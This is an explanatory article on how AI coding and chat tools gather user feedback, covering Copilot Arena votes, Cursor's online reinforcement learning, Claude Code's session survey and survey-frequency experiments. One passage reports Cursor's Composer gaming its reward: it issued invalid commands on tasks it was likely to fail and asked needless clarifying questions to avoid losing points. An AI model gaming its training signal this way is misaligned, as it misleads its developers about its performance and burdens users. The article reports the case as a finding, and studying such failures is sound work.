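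The wait is longer because Copilot Arena deliberately held back the faster completion until the slower one was ready. Otherwise, people might have accepted the first to arrive without seeing the other. Copilot Arena also put the two completions in random order, which did not add to the wait.

An ordinary completion continues the line that the programmer has begun, so only the new part is grey. When Copilot Arena showed two completions, the top one started mid-line and the bottom one showed the whole line. Pilot users found this confusing, so the researchers repeated the beginning of the line in the top completion too, which gave people slightly more to read.

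The extension also reduced the burden on users in other ways. It waited for a half-second pause in typing before requesting completions, and by default it limited each one to 20 lines. If the two completions were identical, it showed only one, so users didn't have to make the kind of pointless comparison that some ChatGPT users complain about.

Users had to switch off other completion tools, such as GitHub Copilot, and let the extension send their current file to its servers, though they could opt out of having their code saved for research. In return they got free access to leading models. Programmers with confidential code were probably less likely to accept these terms, so the votes probably underrepresent their work.

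### Choosing pairs that answer quickly

Pairs are slower than single models because the user has to wait for the slower of the two. If each model independently takes more than two seconds on 20% of requests, the pair takes more than two seconds on 36%.

Copilot Arena compared ten models, and some pairs were much faster than others. The researchers estimated how long each pair takes from past data. They assumed that the waits follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This suits response times, since most are short and a few are very long. They then gave each pair a score, which a computer adjusted to reduce the expected wait, and chose pairs at random with this formula:

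chance of showing a pair = exp(score / temperature) / (sum of exp(score / temperature) over all pairs)

The temperature controls how strongly the scores matter. Suppose there are only three pairs, with scores of 10, 5 and 0:

| Temperature | Fast pair | Middle pair | Slow pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 10 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At a low temperature, users rarely wait long, but the slow pair hardly ever gets compared. Raising the temperature evens out how often each pair appears, until all pairs are equally common and the speed advantage disappears. Chi and colleagues used temperatures between 5 and 10. The median wait was 1.07 seconds, a third less than the 1.61 seconds with equally common pairs, and every model still received at least 2,000 votes.

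### Slow answers get fewer votes

A long wait also affects who votes and which completions they vote on. Chi and colleagues found that the longer a pair of completions took to appear, the less likely the user was to accept either one. Many programmers have presumably started typing again before a slow pair appears.

Suppose half of all pairs appear after one second and get a vote 10% of the time, while the other half appear after three seconds and get a vote 5% of the time. The slow pairs then make up half of what users see but only a third of the votes. If they are slow because the completions are long, the ranking will give too little weight to long completions. Holding back the faster completion until the slower one is ready keeps speed from affecting which one users choose, but they would still vote less often on slow pairs.

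The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers observed naturally occurring delays, and slow pairs may differ from fast ones in other ways. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports the opposite pattern: accepted suggestions took longer to generate than rejected ones. That could be because longer suggestions are more useful, or because programmers who have stopped to think are in no hurry. Accepted suggestions also tended to follow a longer gap since the previous suggestion. A tool's developer could settle the question by adding a short delay to a random sample of completions, though those users would have to wait longer.

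### One vote for every 390 suggestions

In three months, Copilot Arena served more than 4.5 million suggestions to 1,642 users and collected 11,604 votes. That is about one vote per 390 suggestions, or 0.26%, which is lower than the share of turns that Google's engineers rated with thumbs.

The 0.26% probably understates how often people voted on completions they saw. Arena, which hosts the project's leaderboard, reported about 10,000 votes from 100,000 completions in an early post, or 10%. The completion count behind the 0.26% may include completions that the extension generated but never displayed because the programmer had resumed typing. Neither source defines its count, so Copilot Arena's response rate is unknown.

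Votes per user are easier to interpret. Copilot Arena's users cast about seven votes each in three months, or roughly one every two weeks. Google's study collected about one thumbs rating for every two users in nine weeks. Copilot Arena collected about nine times as much feedback per user per week, though its users had chosen to install a tool for comparing models.

### Most people took the top completion

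Users chose the top completion in 86% of votes. The order was random, so the two positions should have won equally often. Many programmers have long been used to pressing Tab, and Shift+Tab takes an extra key.

The habit of accepting the top completion makes the votes much less informative. Suppose some voters always take the top completion and the rest choose on merit, picking the top one half the time. The 86% total then means that 72% of votes went to the top completion regardless of merit and 28% reflected a real choice. The researchers estimate that the highest-ranked model, DeepSeek Coder, would beat the lowest, GPT-4o mini, in only 55% of votes. Without the automatic votes, its win rate would be about 70%. By Lee's rule for sample sizes, detecting the smaller lead takes about 880 votes, compared with 70 votes for the larger one.

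Many votes for the top completion probably meant "good enough" rather than "better than the other". Users took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion and nine to accept the bottom one. When they chose the bottom one, they took longer if the two completions were similar, as you would expect if they were comparing them. Similarity made no such difference when they chose the top one. Chi and colleagues argue that users did consider both completions, because the median time from display to vote was seven seconds, but that is also enough time to read one completion and decide that it will do.

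Models' win rates differed more when their code appeared in the bottom position. In Copilot Arena's early data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 86.7% of its votes in the top position and Gemini Flash won 85%, a negligible difference. In the bottom position, Sonnet won 23.4% and Gemini Flash won 12.8%.

### A different ranking from other tests

Chi and colleagues ranked the models with the Bradley–Terry method and compared their ranking with other leaderboards. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding section and 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's overall ranking. It was between −0.15 and 0.10 with three standard coding tests.

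The researchers think the rankings differ because the tasks do. Coding tests tend to use short, self-contained puzzles, while only 18% of Copilot Arena's tasks were about designing algorithms. Its users mostly needed code that fitted between existing lines, a task that made up only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding questions. This explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and several of the models were too close to rank reliably.

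### What an acceptance leaves out

Copilot Arena would still count a vote if a programmer accepted a completion, then noticed a bug and deleted the code a minute later. People also accept code they know is wrong because editing it is quicker than typing from scratch. Chi and colleagues left to future work the question of how much accepted code programmers keep.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how GitHub counts the accepted characters that users still keep after 30 seconds and after five minutes. An earlier GitHub post, *The road to better completions*, reported that a new model produced 20% more of these retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Retention is a stricter test than acceptance, but five minutes is too short to reveal most bugs.

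Copilot Arena also had no way to record that both completions were bad. A programmer who disliked both could only keep typing, but programmers may also have kept typing because the completions appeared too late, or because they already knew what to write and never looked at them.

GitHub separates suggestions that users explicitly dismiss from those they ignore, but dismissals reflect more than users' judgement of the code. When GitHub stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, dismissals per user fell by 22%, although the model was the same. Users had apparently been dismissing some suggestions because they kept coming back.

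### From votes to a fixed test

By April 2025, according to Chi and colleagues, more than 11,000 people had downloaded Copilot Arena and users had cast over 25,000 votes. The companies Mistral and Inception had used it to test coding models before release.

The extension also let users highlight code, describe a change and choose between two edited versions. In this mode, the answers appeared only when users asked for them. Arena reported about 3,000 votes on six models.

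Ranking each new model this way takes many more votes. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using real requests, collected once, to build a fixed test. The researchers gathered 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users, discarded trivial and repetitive requests, and kept only two programming languages. Experienced programmers then wrote automatic checks for 109 problems. The researchers translated these problems into other human languages, bringing the total to 540.

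Anyone can now run a new model on these problems without interrupting a programmer. The checks also show whether the code works, which an acceptance can't. But the problems cover only requests for which at least one edit was good enough to accept, so they may leave out the hardest ones. They will also become outdated as programmers ask for different things.

In November 2025, Arena moved on to larger tasks with Code Arena, where models build whole web apps, according to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches Code Arena for full cycle AI model evaluation* (2025). Work on Copilot Arena seems to have slowed. A later snapshot in SourcePulse's *copilot-arena* shows no new issues or proposed code changes in the project's repository for 30 days.

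### Letting the faster answer win

In January 2026 the AI company Cognition added Arena Mode to its code editor, Windsurf. Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) explains that two AI agents with hidden names work on the user's task side by side. The user picks one result and continues from there. Users opt in to this mode, and Cognition charges them for one run instead of two.

Arena Mode doesn't hold back the faster agent's answer until the slower one finishes. Cognition calls that usual delay a "speed penalty", because a programmer can correct a quick, good-enough answer and move on. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports 40,000 votes in a week, more than Copilot Arena had collected by April 2025, though Arena Mode was free in its first week. Small, fast models did unusually well, and Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Cognition's own fast model also did well, so the company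 had an interest in counting speed.

A company that wants to know which model writes better code should hold back the faster answer so that people see both, as they did in Copilot Arena. If it wants to know which model people would rather work with, the wait should count, because it is part of the product. But a vote cast before the slower agent finishes isn't evidence about quality, because the voter hasn't compared the results. Recording whether both agents had finished would let the company analyse those votes separately.

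Speed wasn't the only factor in the rankings. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the largest models, came first in the final results in Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), dated 30 June. According to the page, nobody maintains the leaderboard any longer.

### Random comparisons inside chat apps

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects paired votes in chat instead of code. The system interrupts conversations at random in two apps, shows answers from two or three unnamed models and asks the user to pick the best. By July 2025 it had collected 501,003 usable comparisons from 46,611 users, about 11 each. About 98% came from one app, apparently Joyland, where people chat with fictional characters, so the ranking mostly reflects what those users like.

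This is a solicited prompt like ChatGPT's. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the prompt appears or how many people ignore it. They also discard comparisons in which a model refused to answer, so a model that refuses too often isn't penalised.

Copilot Arena chose its pairs of models to save time, whereas Inclusion Arena chooses them to learn more from each vote. It mostly compares models with similar ratings, because a vote adds little information when the result is almost certain. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one model's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one model wins 90% of the time, so a vote on the even match gives nearly three times as much information. In simulations with 10,000 votes, pairing models this way reduced the total variance of the ratings by 37% compared with random pairs.

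If the rule pairs models only with those ranked closest to them, too few comparisons link the top and bottom of the ranking. In the simulations, it worked best when the two models were within about 150 points of each other, a gap at which the stronger one wins about 70% of the time. Close matches may also be harder for users to judge, so the burden on users may fall slightly less than the number of questions does.

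### Training on accepted suggestions

Some coding tools use acceptances to train the model as well as to rank it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor did this with Tab, its completion model. In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

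0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This is a very simple form of Horvitz's rule for interruptions, with the penalty for a bad suggestion set at a third of the reward for a good one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's length and other factors.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version to users every 1.5 to 2 hours and learned from their reactions. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

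If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, but saw fewer unwanted ones. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't give the actual acceptance rate. The result shows that feedback collected without asking users questions can reduce interruptions, but not that the accepted code was any better.

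How a tool defines a rejection also matters. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) trains models to decide when to offer a completion and which ones to hide, and counts ignored suggestions as rejections. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source version of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Half of the people who chose the bottom completion in Copilot Arena took more than nine seconds. A single suggestion is quicker to judge than a pair, but a ten-second limit would still count some slow acceptances as rejections, probably most often for long or difficult code.

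Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes using signals such as whether edits stay in the code and whether the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction. In an A/B test, edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.1%.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This gave users extra questions to answer. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the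 model was editing less and less.

GitHub takes a more cautious approach with the Copilot model it described in November 2026. Another AI model grades suggestions during training, and GitHub then compares versions in A/B tests by measuring how often people accept or dismiss suggestions and how many of the suggested characters they keep. The grader may have its own biases, but Copilot isn't directly rewarded when people accept its suggestions. GitHub looks at these measures together because a model that makes more suggestions can get more acceptances while interrupting people more often.

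## Claude Code's session survey

Cursor and GitHub learn from what programmers do with suggested code, but Anthropic also sometimes asks Claude Code users, while they work, "How is Claude doing this session?" They can type a rating from 1 (lowest) to 3, or 0 to dismiss the question. One keystroke is about the least effort a prompt can require, yet some programmers found this one so annoying that they treated it as a bug.

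### Complaints and replies in 2025

In 2025 the user jmward01 filed *Bug Report*, issue 8036 on Claude Code's GitHub page, calling the question distracting and asking Anthropic for a way to turn it off permanently. Programmers took up the complaint on Hacker News early that November, and Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team answered some of them. frontpage has a copy of the thread.

| What users reported | What Cherny replied |
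|---|---|
| Two prompts in one session, and four in one day | Nobody should see it more than once every few days |
| Prompts at the very start of a session | This was a bug, which should have been fixed a few days earlier |
| Suspicion that Anthropic trains on the answers | Anthropic doesn't train on them |
| No visible way to turn the survey off | Users can do it with an environment variable or in the settings file |

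People who post complaints are unusually annoyed, so the thread doesn't show how many users saw too many prompts. But Cherny confirmed that Claude Code had been showing the survey too often, and said the cause was a misconfiguration on Anthropic's side. It's less clear that the fix worked for everyone, because the user who counted four prompts in a day had already read that Anthropic had cut the frequency tenfold.

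A sampling rate alone can't meet Cherny's target, because Claude Code applies it to each eligible session. At a rate of 1 in 30, a programmer with ten eligible sessions a day would see the question every three days on average, but one with 40 would see it more than once a day. Keeping everyone below one prompt every few days also requires a cool-off period, which would stop the heaviest users from dominating the ratings too. Anthropic hasn't published a cool-off period for this survey or explained what makes a session eligible.

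### Answers given too early, or in anger

People asked for a rating at the start of a session have nothing to judge yet. They may dismiss the question, guess, or rate the previous session instead. Suppose 30% of ratings come from such prompts and half of those are good, while 80% of later ratings are good. Overall, 71% of ratings would be good. If the company stopped asking at the start, that figure would rise to 80%, and a manager who didn't know about the change might think the model had improved.

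Early prompts also make real changes harder to see. If a new version lowered satisfaction by ten points among people who had used it, the combined figure would fall by only seven. The company would need about twice as many ratings to detect the drop.

Frequent prompts can distort ratings in a different way. In frontpage's copy of the thread, one user recommends always giving the lowest score when a pop-up like this appears. Another gives Microsoft Teams calls two stars because the rating window appears after every call. A third points out that Teams asks for a written explanation after two stars but not after four, so people in a hurry may choose four or five to close the window.

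Bertram and colleagues warned that people who are angry about being asked may give low scores. The Teams example suggests that impatience can also raise scores if a high rating is the quickest way to close the survey. Any answer to Claude Code's survey takes one key, so impatient users have less reason to favour a particular rating, but angry users can still give a low score in protest as easily as they can give an honest one.

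### Turning the survey off or down

Users could turn the survey off by the time of the Hacker News thread, but they had to find out that the setting existed and then edit it. Several wanted a button on the survey itself to turn it off. Cherny also replied that companies can turn the survey off for everyone through the settings they manage.

Anthropic announced in its *Changelog* for version 2.1.76, released before 18 April 2026, that administrators could change the survey's sampling rate with a setting called feedbackSurveyRate. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, individual users can now set it too, and the same rate applies in Claude Code's VS Code extension.

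The documentation now lists several ways to reduce or stop the survey, some of which stop other things too:

| Setting | Effect on the survey | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|
| feedbackSurveyRate, from 0 to 1 | Changes the chance that an eligible session gets the question; 0 turns it off | Nothing |
| CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY | Turns it off | Nothing |
| DISABLE_TELEMETRY | Turns it off | Usage metrics |
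| CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC | Turns it off | Other non-essential traffic, such as error reports |

These settings remove different people from the sample. Someone who turns off only the survey probably dislikes being asked, while someone who turns off telemetry may not mind the question but want to share as little data as possible. Companies with strict security rules may remove hundreds of programmers at once, including many who would have answered. Anthropic would then learn less about how well Claude Code works in those companies.

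Permanent opt-outs also accumulate. Suppose 80% of a fixed group of users stay satisfied and the other 20% stay dissatisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones turn the survey off each month, after a year about 87% of the users still receiving the survey will be satisfied. The ratings would improve by seven points without any change in the product. New users would slow this drift, and Anthropic could measure it by tracking users who joined in the same month.

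Removing the off switch wouldn't necessarily give better data. Users who can't turn the survey off may ignore it, which removes them from the results anyway, or give the lowest score out of spite. An honest answer from an annoyed user is useful, but the off switch may remove more protest votes than honest answers, and Anthropic can't tell from the ratings alone whether it does.

An adjustable rate lets users ask for fewer prompts instead of none, but it also gives different groups different chances of being asked. If two companies run the same number of eligible sessions, and one sets the rate at 0.05 while the other leaves it at 0.005, programmers at the first will see ten times as many prompts. To estimate satisfaction across both, Anthropic would have to know which rate applied to each rating and give those from the second company ten times the weight.

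The 0.005 in this example is Claude Code's default rate for companies that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It means the survey appears in one of every 200 eligible sessions, so a programmer with ten eligible sessions a day would see it about once every 20 working days. One user reported four prompts in a single day, which would take about 800 eligible sessions at this rate.

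For everyone else, Anthropic sets the default remotely and hasn't published it. Setting it remotely lets the company ask more people just after a release and fewer later, without waiting for users to install an update, but a wrong setting could annoy many people at once.

In version 2.1.136, Anthropic let organisations that want the ratings for themselves turn the survey back on if they collect answers through OpenTelemetry, a common system for gathering data about software. The site claudekit, which follows Claude Code updates, dates this version to 8 May 2026. If an organisation blocks non-essential traffic, Claude Code sends the ratings only to that organisation's own collector, so Anthropic's sample still leaves out its programmers.

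### Digits typed for something else

Programmers often type numbers for reasons unrelated to the survey. One Hacker News user described starting a numbered to-do list just as the question appeared, so the first digit was recorded as a rating. Anthropic released version 2.1.179 on 17 June 2026, according to Matins (2026), a site that summarizes new versions of Claude Code. The release fixed a fault in which, according to Anthropic, the survey captured a single-digit reply immediately after a turn completed.

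This fault matters most when Claude ends a turn by offering numbered options. A user who types "1" to choose the first option would instead give Claude the lowest rating, and would presumably have to answer again. The fix came seven months after the thread, but it may not address the same problem, because the release note covers replies typed right after a turn and someone writing a to-do list might start a minute later.

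Accidental ratings probably skew low, because lists start at 1 and people may often pick the first option Claude suggests. Suppose Claude Code shows 1,000 survey prompts and 100 people answer deliberately, with 80 threes, 15 twos and five ones. Another 20 answer by accident, with three threes, five twos and 12 ones. The share of threes falls from 80% to 69%, and the share of ones rises from 5% to 14%. Accidents happen on only 2% of prompts but account for 12 of the 17 lowest ratings.

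Accidental answers distort the results this much because few people answer on purpose. If 500 people had answered deliberately in the same proportions, the same 20 accidents would have raised the share of ones only from 5% to 7%. A low response rate therefore makes a survey more vulnerable to stray keystrokes as well as to non-response bias.

The fix may also have raised the average rating. Comparisons of May with July 2026 should therefore separate the two versions of the survey or leave out answers that arrived within about a second of the question. A letter, or a key combination that nobody uses when writing a message, would cause fewer accidental answers than a digit, though users might take longer to learn it.

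For some users, answering the survey by accident does more harm than recording a wrong data point. The programmer with the to-do list worked for a company whose lawyers had approved Claude Code on condition that nobody ever sent Anthropic feedback, because feedback might let Anthropic retain data, so one mistyped digit could lead to a report to the security team.

### Can the ratings reveal a bad release?

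Cherny said the purpose of the question was to notice faults in Claude Code sooner. That is difficult when a fault affects only some users. Claude Code's quality declined in spring 2026 after three changes that each affected a different part of the traffic at a different time. Staff began investigating reports in early March, but Anthropic says the reports were hard to distinguish at first from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic was referring to feedback in general, not specifically to the survey.

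Such faults are easy to miss. Suppose a change affects 20% of sessions and cuts the share of good ratings in those sessions from 80% to 60%. The overall share then falls only from 80% to 76%. To have a 90% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 2,250 ratings from before the change and another 2,250 from after it. With a sampling rate of 0.005 and a response rate of 10%, collecting each set would take about 4.5 million eligible sessions.

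If the company knew which sessions to compare, it would need only about 105 ratings from that group in each period, which means collecting roughly 525 from all users. A drop confined to one operating system or terminal program is much easier to find if the company records these details with each rating. But checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% significance level, about one will appear to have changed even if none has.

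The survey also needs to detect faults quickly. One of the three changes, an instruction meant to make Claude less wordy, was in place for only four days, from 16 to 20 April. A survey with too few ratings might detect a fault like that only after staff had removed it. Raising the sampling rate for a few days after each release would help, provided the cool-off period still limited how often each user saw the survey.

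### What a rating sends to Anthropic

Many complaints in 2025 were about privacy as much as frequency. One blogger, at Key Discussions, suspected that even pressing 0 gave Anthropic permission to train on the whole session. The blogger had opted out of training, and knew that a thumbs up or down in Claude lets Anthropic store the conversation for up to five years and train on it. After pressing 0, the blogger saw a brief message of thanks for the feedback and for helping to improve Anthropic's models. *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt*, the resulting post from that year, therefore advises people not to touch the survey.

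The message was poorly worded for people who had just declined to answer, but it doesn't show what data Claude Code sent. According to the terms Anthropic now publishes, any response, including "Dismiss", records only the rating, not the conversation or the user's code, and Anthropic can't use the answers for training. Anthropic explicitly contrasts the survey with the thumbs buttons.

It is unclear exactly what data the survey sends to Anthropic. Cherny wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic collects the numeric rating and "some metadata", such as the operating system and terminal. In the same thread, jmward01 pointed out that the documentation listed only the number, and asked exactly what else Anthropic collected. The current terms still list only the rating. A company that has promised its clients to control all outgoing data needs the full list, even though the metadata sounds harmless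 and would help Anthropic trace faults.

Sharing the session is now a separate step. After the rating, some users see another question: "Can Anthropic look at your session transcript to help us improve Claude Code?" They have three choices:

- **Yes** uploads the conversation, the transcripts of any subagents (additional AI agents that Claude started for parts of the task) and the raw session log. Claude Code first removes passwords of certain recognisable kinds, such as API keys, but leaves source code and file contents as they are. Anthropic keeps shared transcripts for up to six months and can't train on them.
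- **No** sends nothing.
- **Don't ask again** sends nothing and stops this second question in future sessions.

Separating the questions lets people rate a confidential session without sharing it. ChatGPT users who have opted out of training don't have that choice, since clicking thumbs up or down may release the entire conversation. But separating them also means Anthropic receives far fewer transcripts that could explain the ratings. If 10% of people answer the survey and 20% of those share their session, then at a sampling rate of 0.005 Anthropic receives one transcript for every 10,000 eligible sessions. The shared sessions will underrepresent confidential work, and users at organisations whose contracts bar Anthropic from retaining data never see the second question.

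"Don't ask again" is close to the button that users had wanted, but it applies only to transcripts. Anyone who wants to stop the rating question still has to change a setting. Prisma, which makes database software, lets users of its command-line tool pause its survey question without changing a setting. The tool asks how likely they are to recommend Prisma, from 0 to 10, and pressing Enter without a number stops the question on that machine for at least three months.

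Claude Code also has to save a user's refusal correctly. In January 2026, users complained about a different Claude Code prompt in the Hacker News thread *Claude keeps nagging about "Help improve Claude" inspite of previous decline*. A member of the Claude Code team replied that people who had declined shouldn't see the prompt again, and began investigating why Claude Code wasn't remembering their choice. Faults like this could make users doubt that any setting for turning off prompts works.

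### Cursor's "How did the agent do?"

Cursor received similar complaints in 2026 about a pop-up that asks "How did the agent do?" and had no off switch. A paying customer using a version from May 2026 called it intrusive marketing in a Cursor forum thread titled *Instrusive marketing needs to stop*. Cursor's staff replied that the answers help them refine the model's behaviour, and promised to tell the customer if they released a way to opt out or see fewer prompts. The customer took this to mean that Cursor had no plans for an off switch, and objected to being a "guinea pig".

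Another user, A_K2, counted ten of these pop-ups in ten minutes, all in one chat. A Cursor staff member first suggested that rapid-fire chats might explain it, and said they personally saw the question about once every ten chats. Cursor later found and fixed a configuration issue that had shown the prompt much too often to some users. As with Claude Code, users complained about the effects of a wrong setting before the company noticed it.

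A fault that affects few users can still skew the ratings. Going by these two accounts, A_K2 saw about 100 times as many prompts per chat as the member of staff. If the fault affected 1% of users this badly, and everyone had the same number of chats, that 1% would have received about half of all prompts. Cursor hasn't published how many users were affected or how they responded. But unless most of them ignored the pop-up, Cursor's ratings from that period may largely reflect a small group of users who were constantly interrupted.

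Cursor could limit the damage by counting at most one rating per user per day. It could also have caught the fault sooner by monitoring how many prompts each user receives, as well as the average. In the example, the average user would see only about twice as many prompts as usual, while the worst-affected 1% would see 100 times as many. A hard limit on prompts per person, separate from the sampling rate, would have protected A_K2 even with the wrong configuration.

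## HabitLab and LinkedIn: experiments on how often to ask

Anthropic and Cursor learned from complaints that they were asking some users for feedback too often. But complaints can't show how many people stop using a product because of its questions, or how many would have stayed if it had asked half as often. To find out, a company has to randomly vary how often it asks. The browser extension HabitLab and the professional network LinkedIn have both done this. Neither is a chat product, so their results are only a rough guide to how chat users would react.

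### Four prompt rates in HabitLab

HabitLab helps people spend less time on websites they find distracting, such as Facebook or YouTube. When a user opens one of these sites, HabitLab may show a timer, hide the news feed or close the tab after a countdown. In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) studied a question that appeared at the start of a visit and let the user choose a light, medium or heavy-handed intervention, or none.

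In a 528-day experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,108 users to see this question on 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of their visits. On visits without the question, HabitLab reused the user's last answer.

| Visits with the question | Rate of leaving, relative to 100% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.78–1.12 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.66–0.92 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.78–1.08 |
| 100% | 1 | – |

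At any given time, the remaining users in the 25% group were leaving at a rate 22% lower than those in the 100% group, who saw the question on every visit. By the time half of the 100% group had left, about 42% of the 25% group would have left. Nearly everyone eventually left (1,029 of the 1,108), so the questions mainly affected how soon people left.

Users who never saw the questions left at about the same rate as those who saw them every time. If the questions only annoyed people, users who never saw them should have stayed longest. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that an occasional question reminds people that HabitLab is there and gives them a sense of control. But the evidence for a benefit is weak. If the groups were about the same size, the difference between the 25% and 0% groups is only borderline significant.

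Any such benefit is also unlikely to carry over to chat, because HabitLab's question changes what the user sees next, which a chat rating rarely does. The harm from constant questions seems more likely to carry over.

Answering took a median of 1.55 seconds, though this leaves out people who ignored the question. In a separate test, HabitLab showed the question on a random half of visits, and there was no significant difference in how long those visits lasted. Lost time therefore doesn't explain why people left. Many users told the researchers they had uninstalled HabitLab because the questions annoyed them, which measuring time alone would not have shown.

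HabitLab would have lost little information by asking less often, because people's choices were stable. The researchers simulated lower frequencies and predicted that each user would make the same choice as when last asked. The prediction was right 96.1% of the time with at most one question an hour, 94.7% with one a day and 92.8% with one a week. Chat ratings are less predictable, since someone who liked an answer about taxes may dislike the next one about a recipe. A chat company can still ask each person rarely if it only needs an average across many users.

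Letting users set the frequency may not solve the problem. When HabitLab asked 644 users when it should ask again, the most common choice was the next visit (44%), rather than an hour, a day or a week later. That frequency had driven people away fastest in the experiment. People may misjudge how often they will tolerate being asked, or those who answer a second question may be unusually tolerant of questions.

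### Taking turns at LinkedIn

LinkedIn surveys its members by email and inside its apps. Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Scalable Online Survey Framework* why the obvious way to choose people gives a biased sample. That method is to pick a random share of each day's visitors, then not survey them again during a cool-off period.

Suppose an app has 1,000 members who visit every day and 1,000 who visit one day in ten. Each day it surveys 5% of the visitors it hasn't surveyed in the past 90 days. On the first day, about 9% of the surveys go to occasional visitors. Some months later, that share has risen to about 27%, because most of the daily visitors have been surveyed too recently to be asked again. If occasional visitors are less satisfied, the average score will fall even though no one's opinion has changed.

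LinkedIn avoids this by having members take turns. For surveys inside an app, the scheme works as follows:

1. A formula converts each member's ID into a number between 0 and 100. The numbers are spread out as if at random, but a member's number never changes.
2. LinkedIn divides this range into equal parts, so that each part contains a random group of members.
3. For one week, only members of the first group can see the survey, and only if they use the app that week.
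4. The next week, the survey moves on to the second group. After the last group has had its turn, the rotation starts again.

The rotation includes a cool-off period. With 13 groups, for example, at least 12 weeks pass between a member's turns. For emails, LinkedIn moves to a new group every day and leaves at least 30 days between any two surveys to the same member, and 90 days before repeating the same survey.

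Taking turns doesn't give everyone an equal chance of seeing a survey in the app. In the example, all the daily visitors would open the app during their week, but only about 52% of the occasional visitors would. Still, if people's habits don't change, this imbalance stays the same from week to week, so it distorts trends much less.

Some LinkedIn surveys follow a particular action, such as a search. If LinkedIn surveyed 1% of each day's searchers, someone who searched on 20 days in a month would have an 18% chance of getting a survey, while someone who searched once would have a 1% chance. LinkedIn therefore counts only a member's first search of the month, which gives both people the same chance. But most surveys then go out early in the month, so a fault in the first week could distort the whole month's results. A chat company that asks for a rating after people regenerate an answer could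 use the same rule.

Because the groups are random, LinkedIn can also measure how a survey affects business metrics by comparing members whose turn it is with everyone else. Surveys consistently lowered these metrics in the short term, but with a proper cool-off period the effect disappeared in the medium and long term. Duan and colleagues don't name the metrics or say how far they fell, but they note that a survey pushes other content down the screen and may take clicks from articles and ads.

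This suggests that an occasional survey does little lasting harm. Without figures, though, readers can't tell whether LinkedIn could have detected a small permanent loss. LinkedIn also compared a survey with no survey, rather than frequent surveys with rare ones, so the result doesn't show how short the cool-off period could be before the harm lasted.

### A few seconds' difference in timing

How much a question disrupts a user also depends on what they are doing when it appears. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, interrupted 12 people as they planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails. At each interruption, they had to pick the best title for a news article.

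In earlier experiments, the researchers had measured people's pupils to find the points between steps where these tasks took the least and the most mental effort. When people edited a document, effort was lowest after the last edit, just before they saved the file, and highest when they had placed the cursor and were about to type.

| Moment of interruption | Seconds to resume the task | Annoyance rating |
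|---|---|---|
| Least mental effort | 2.06 | 1.69 |
| Random | 5.66 | 2.35 |
| Most mental effort | 6.69 | 2.07 |
| No interruption | – | 1.26 |

People resumed their task about three times as fast when interrupted at the easiest point as when interrupted at the hardest. The differences in annoyance between the three moments were borderline. Software would usually have to wait only a few seconds for the better moment.

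*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a program that looks for such moments automatically and delays notifications until the user reaches a breakpoint, a natural boundary between two activities. For a programmer, a small breakpoint might be switching from editing code to testing it, and a large one might be leaving the code to put on some music. The researchers had found in earlier experiments that interruptions at larger breakpoints were less disruptive. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports that waiting for breakpoints reduced frustration, although the software was worse than the researchers had expected at telling large breakpoints from small ones.

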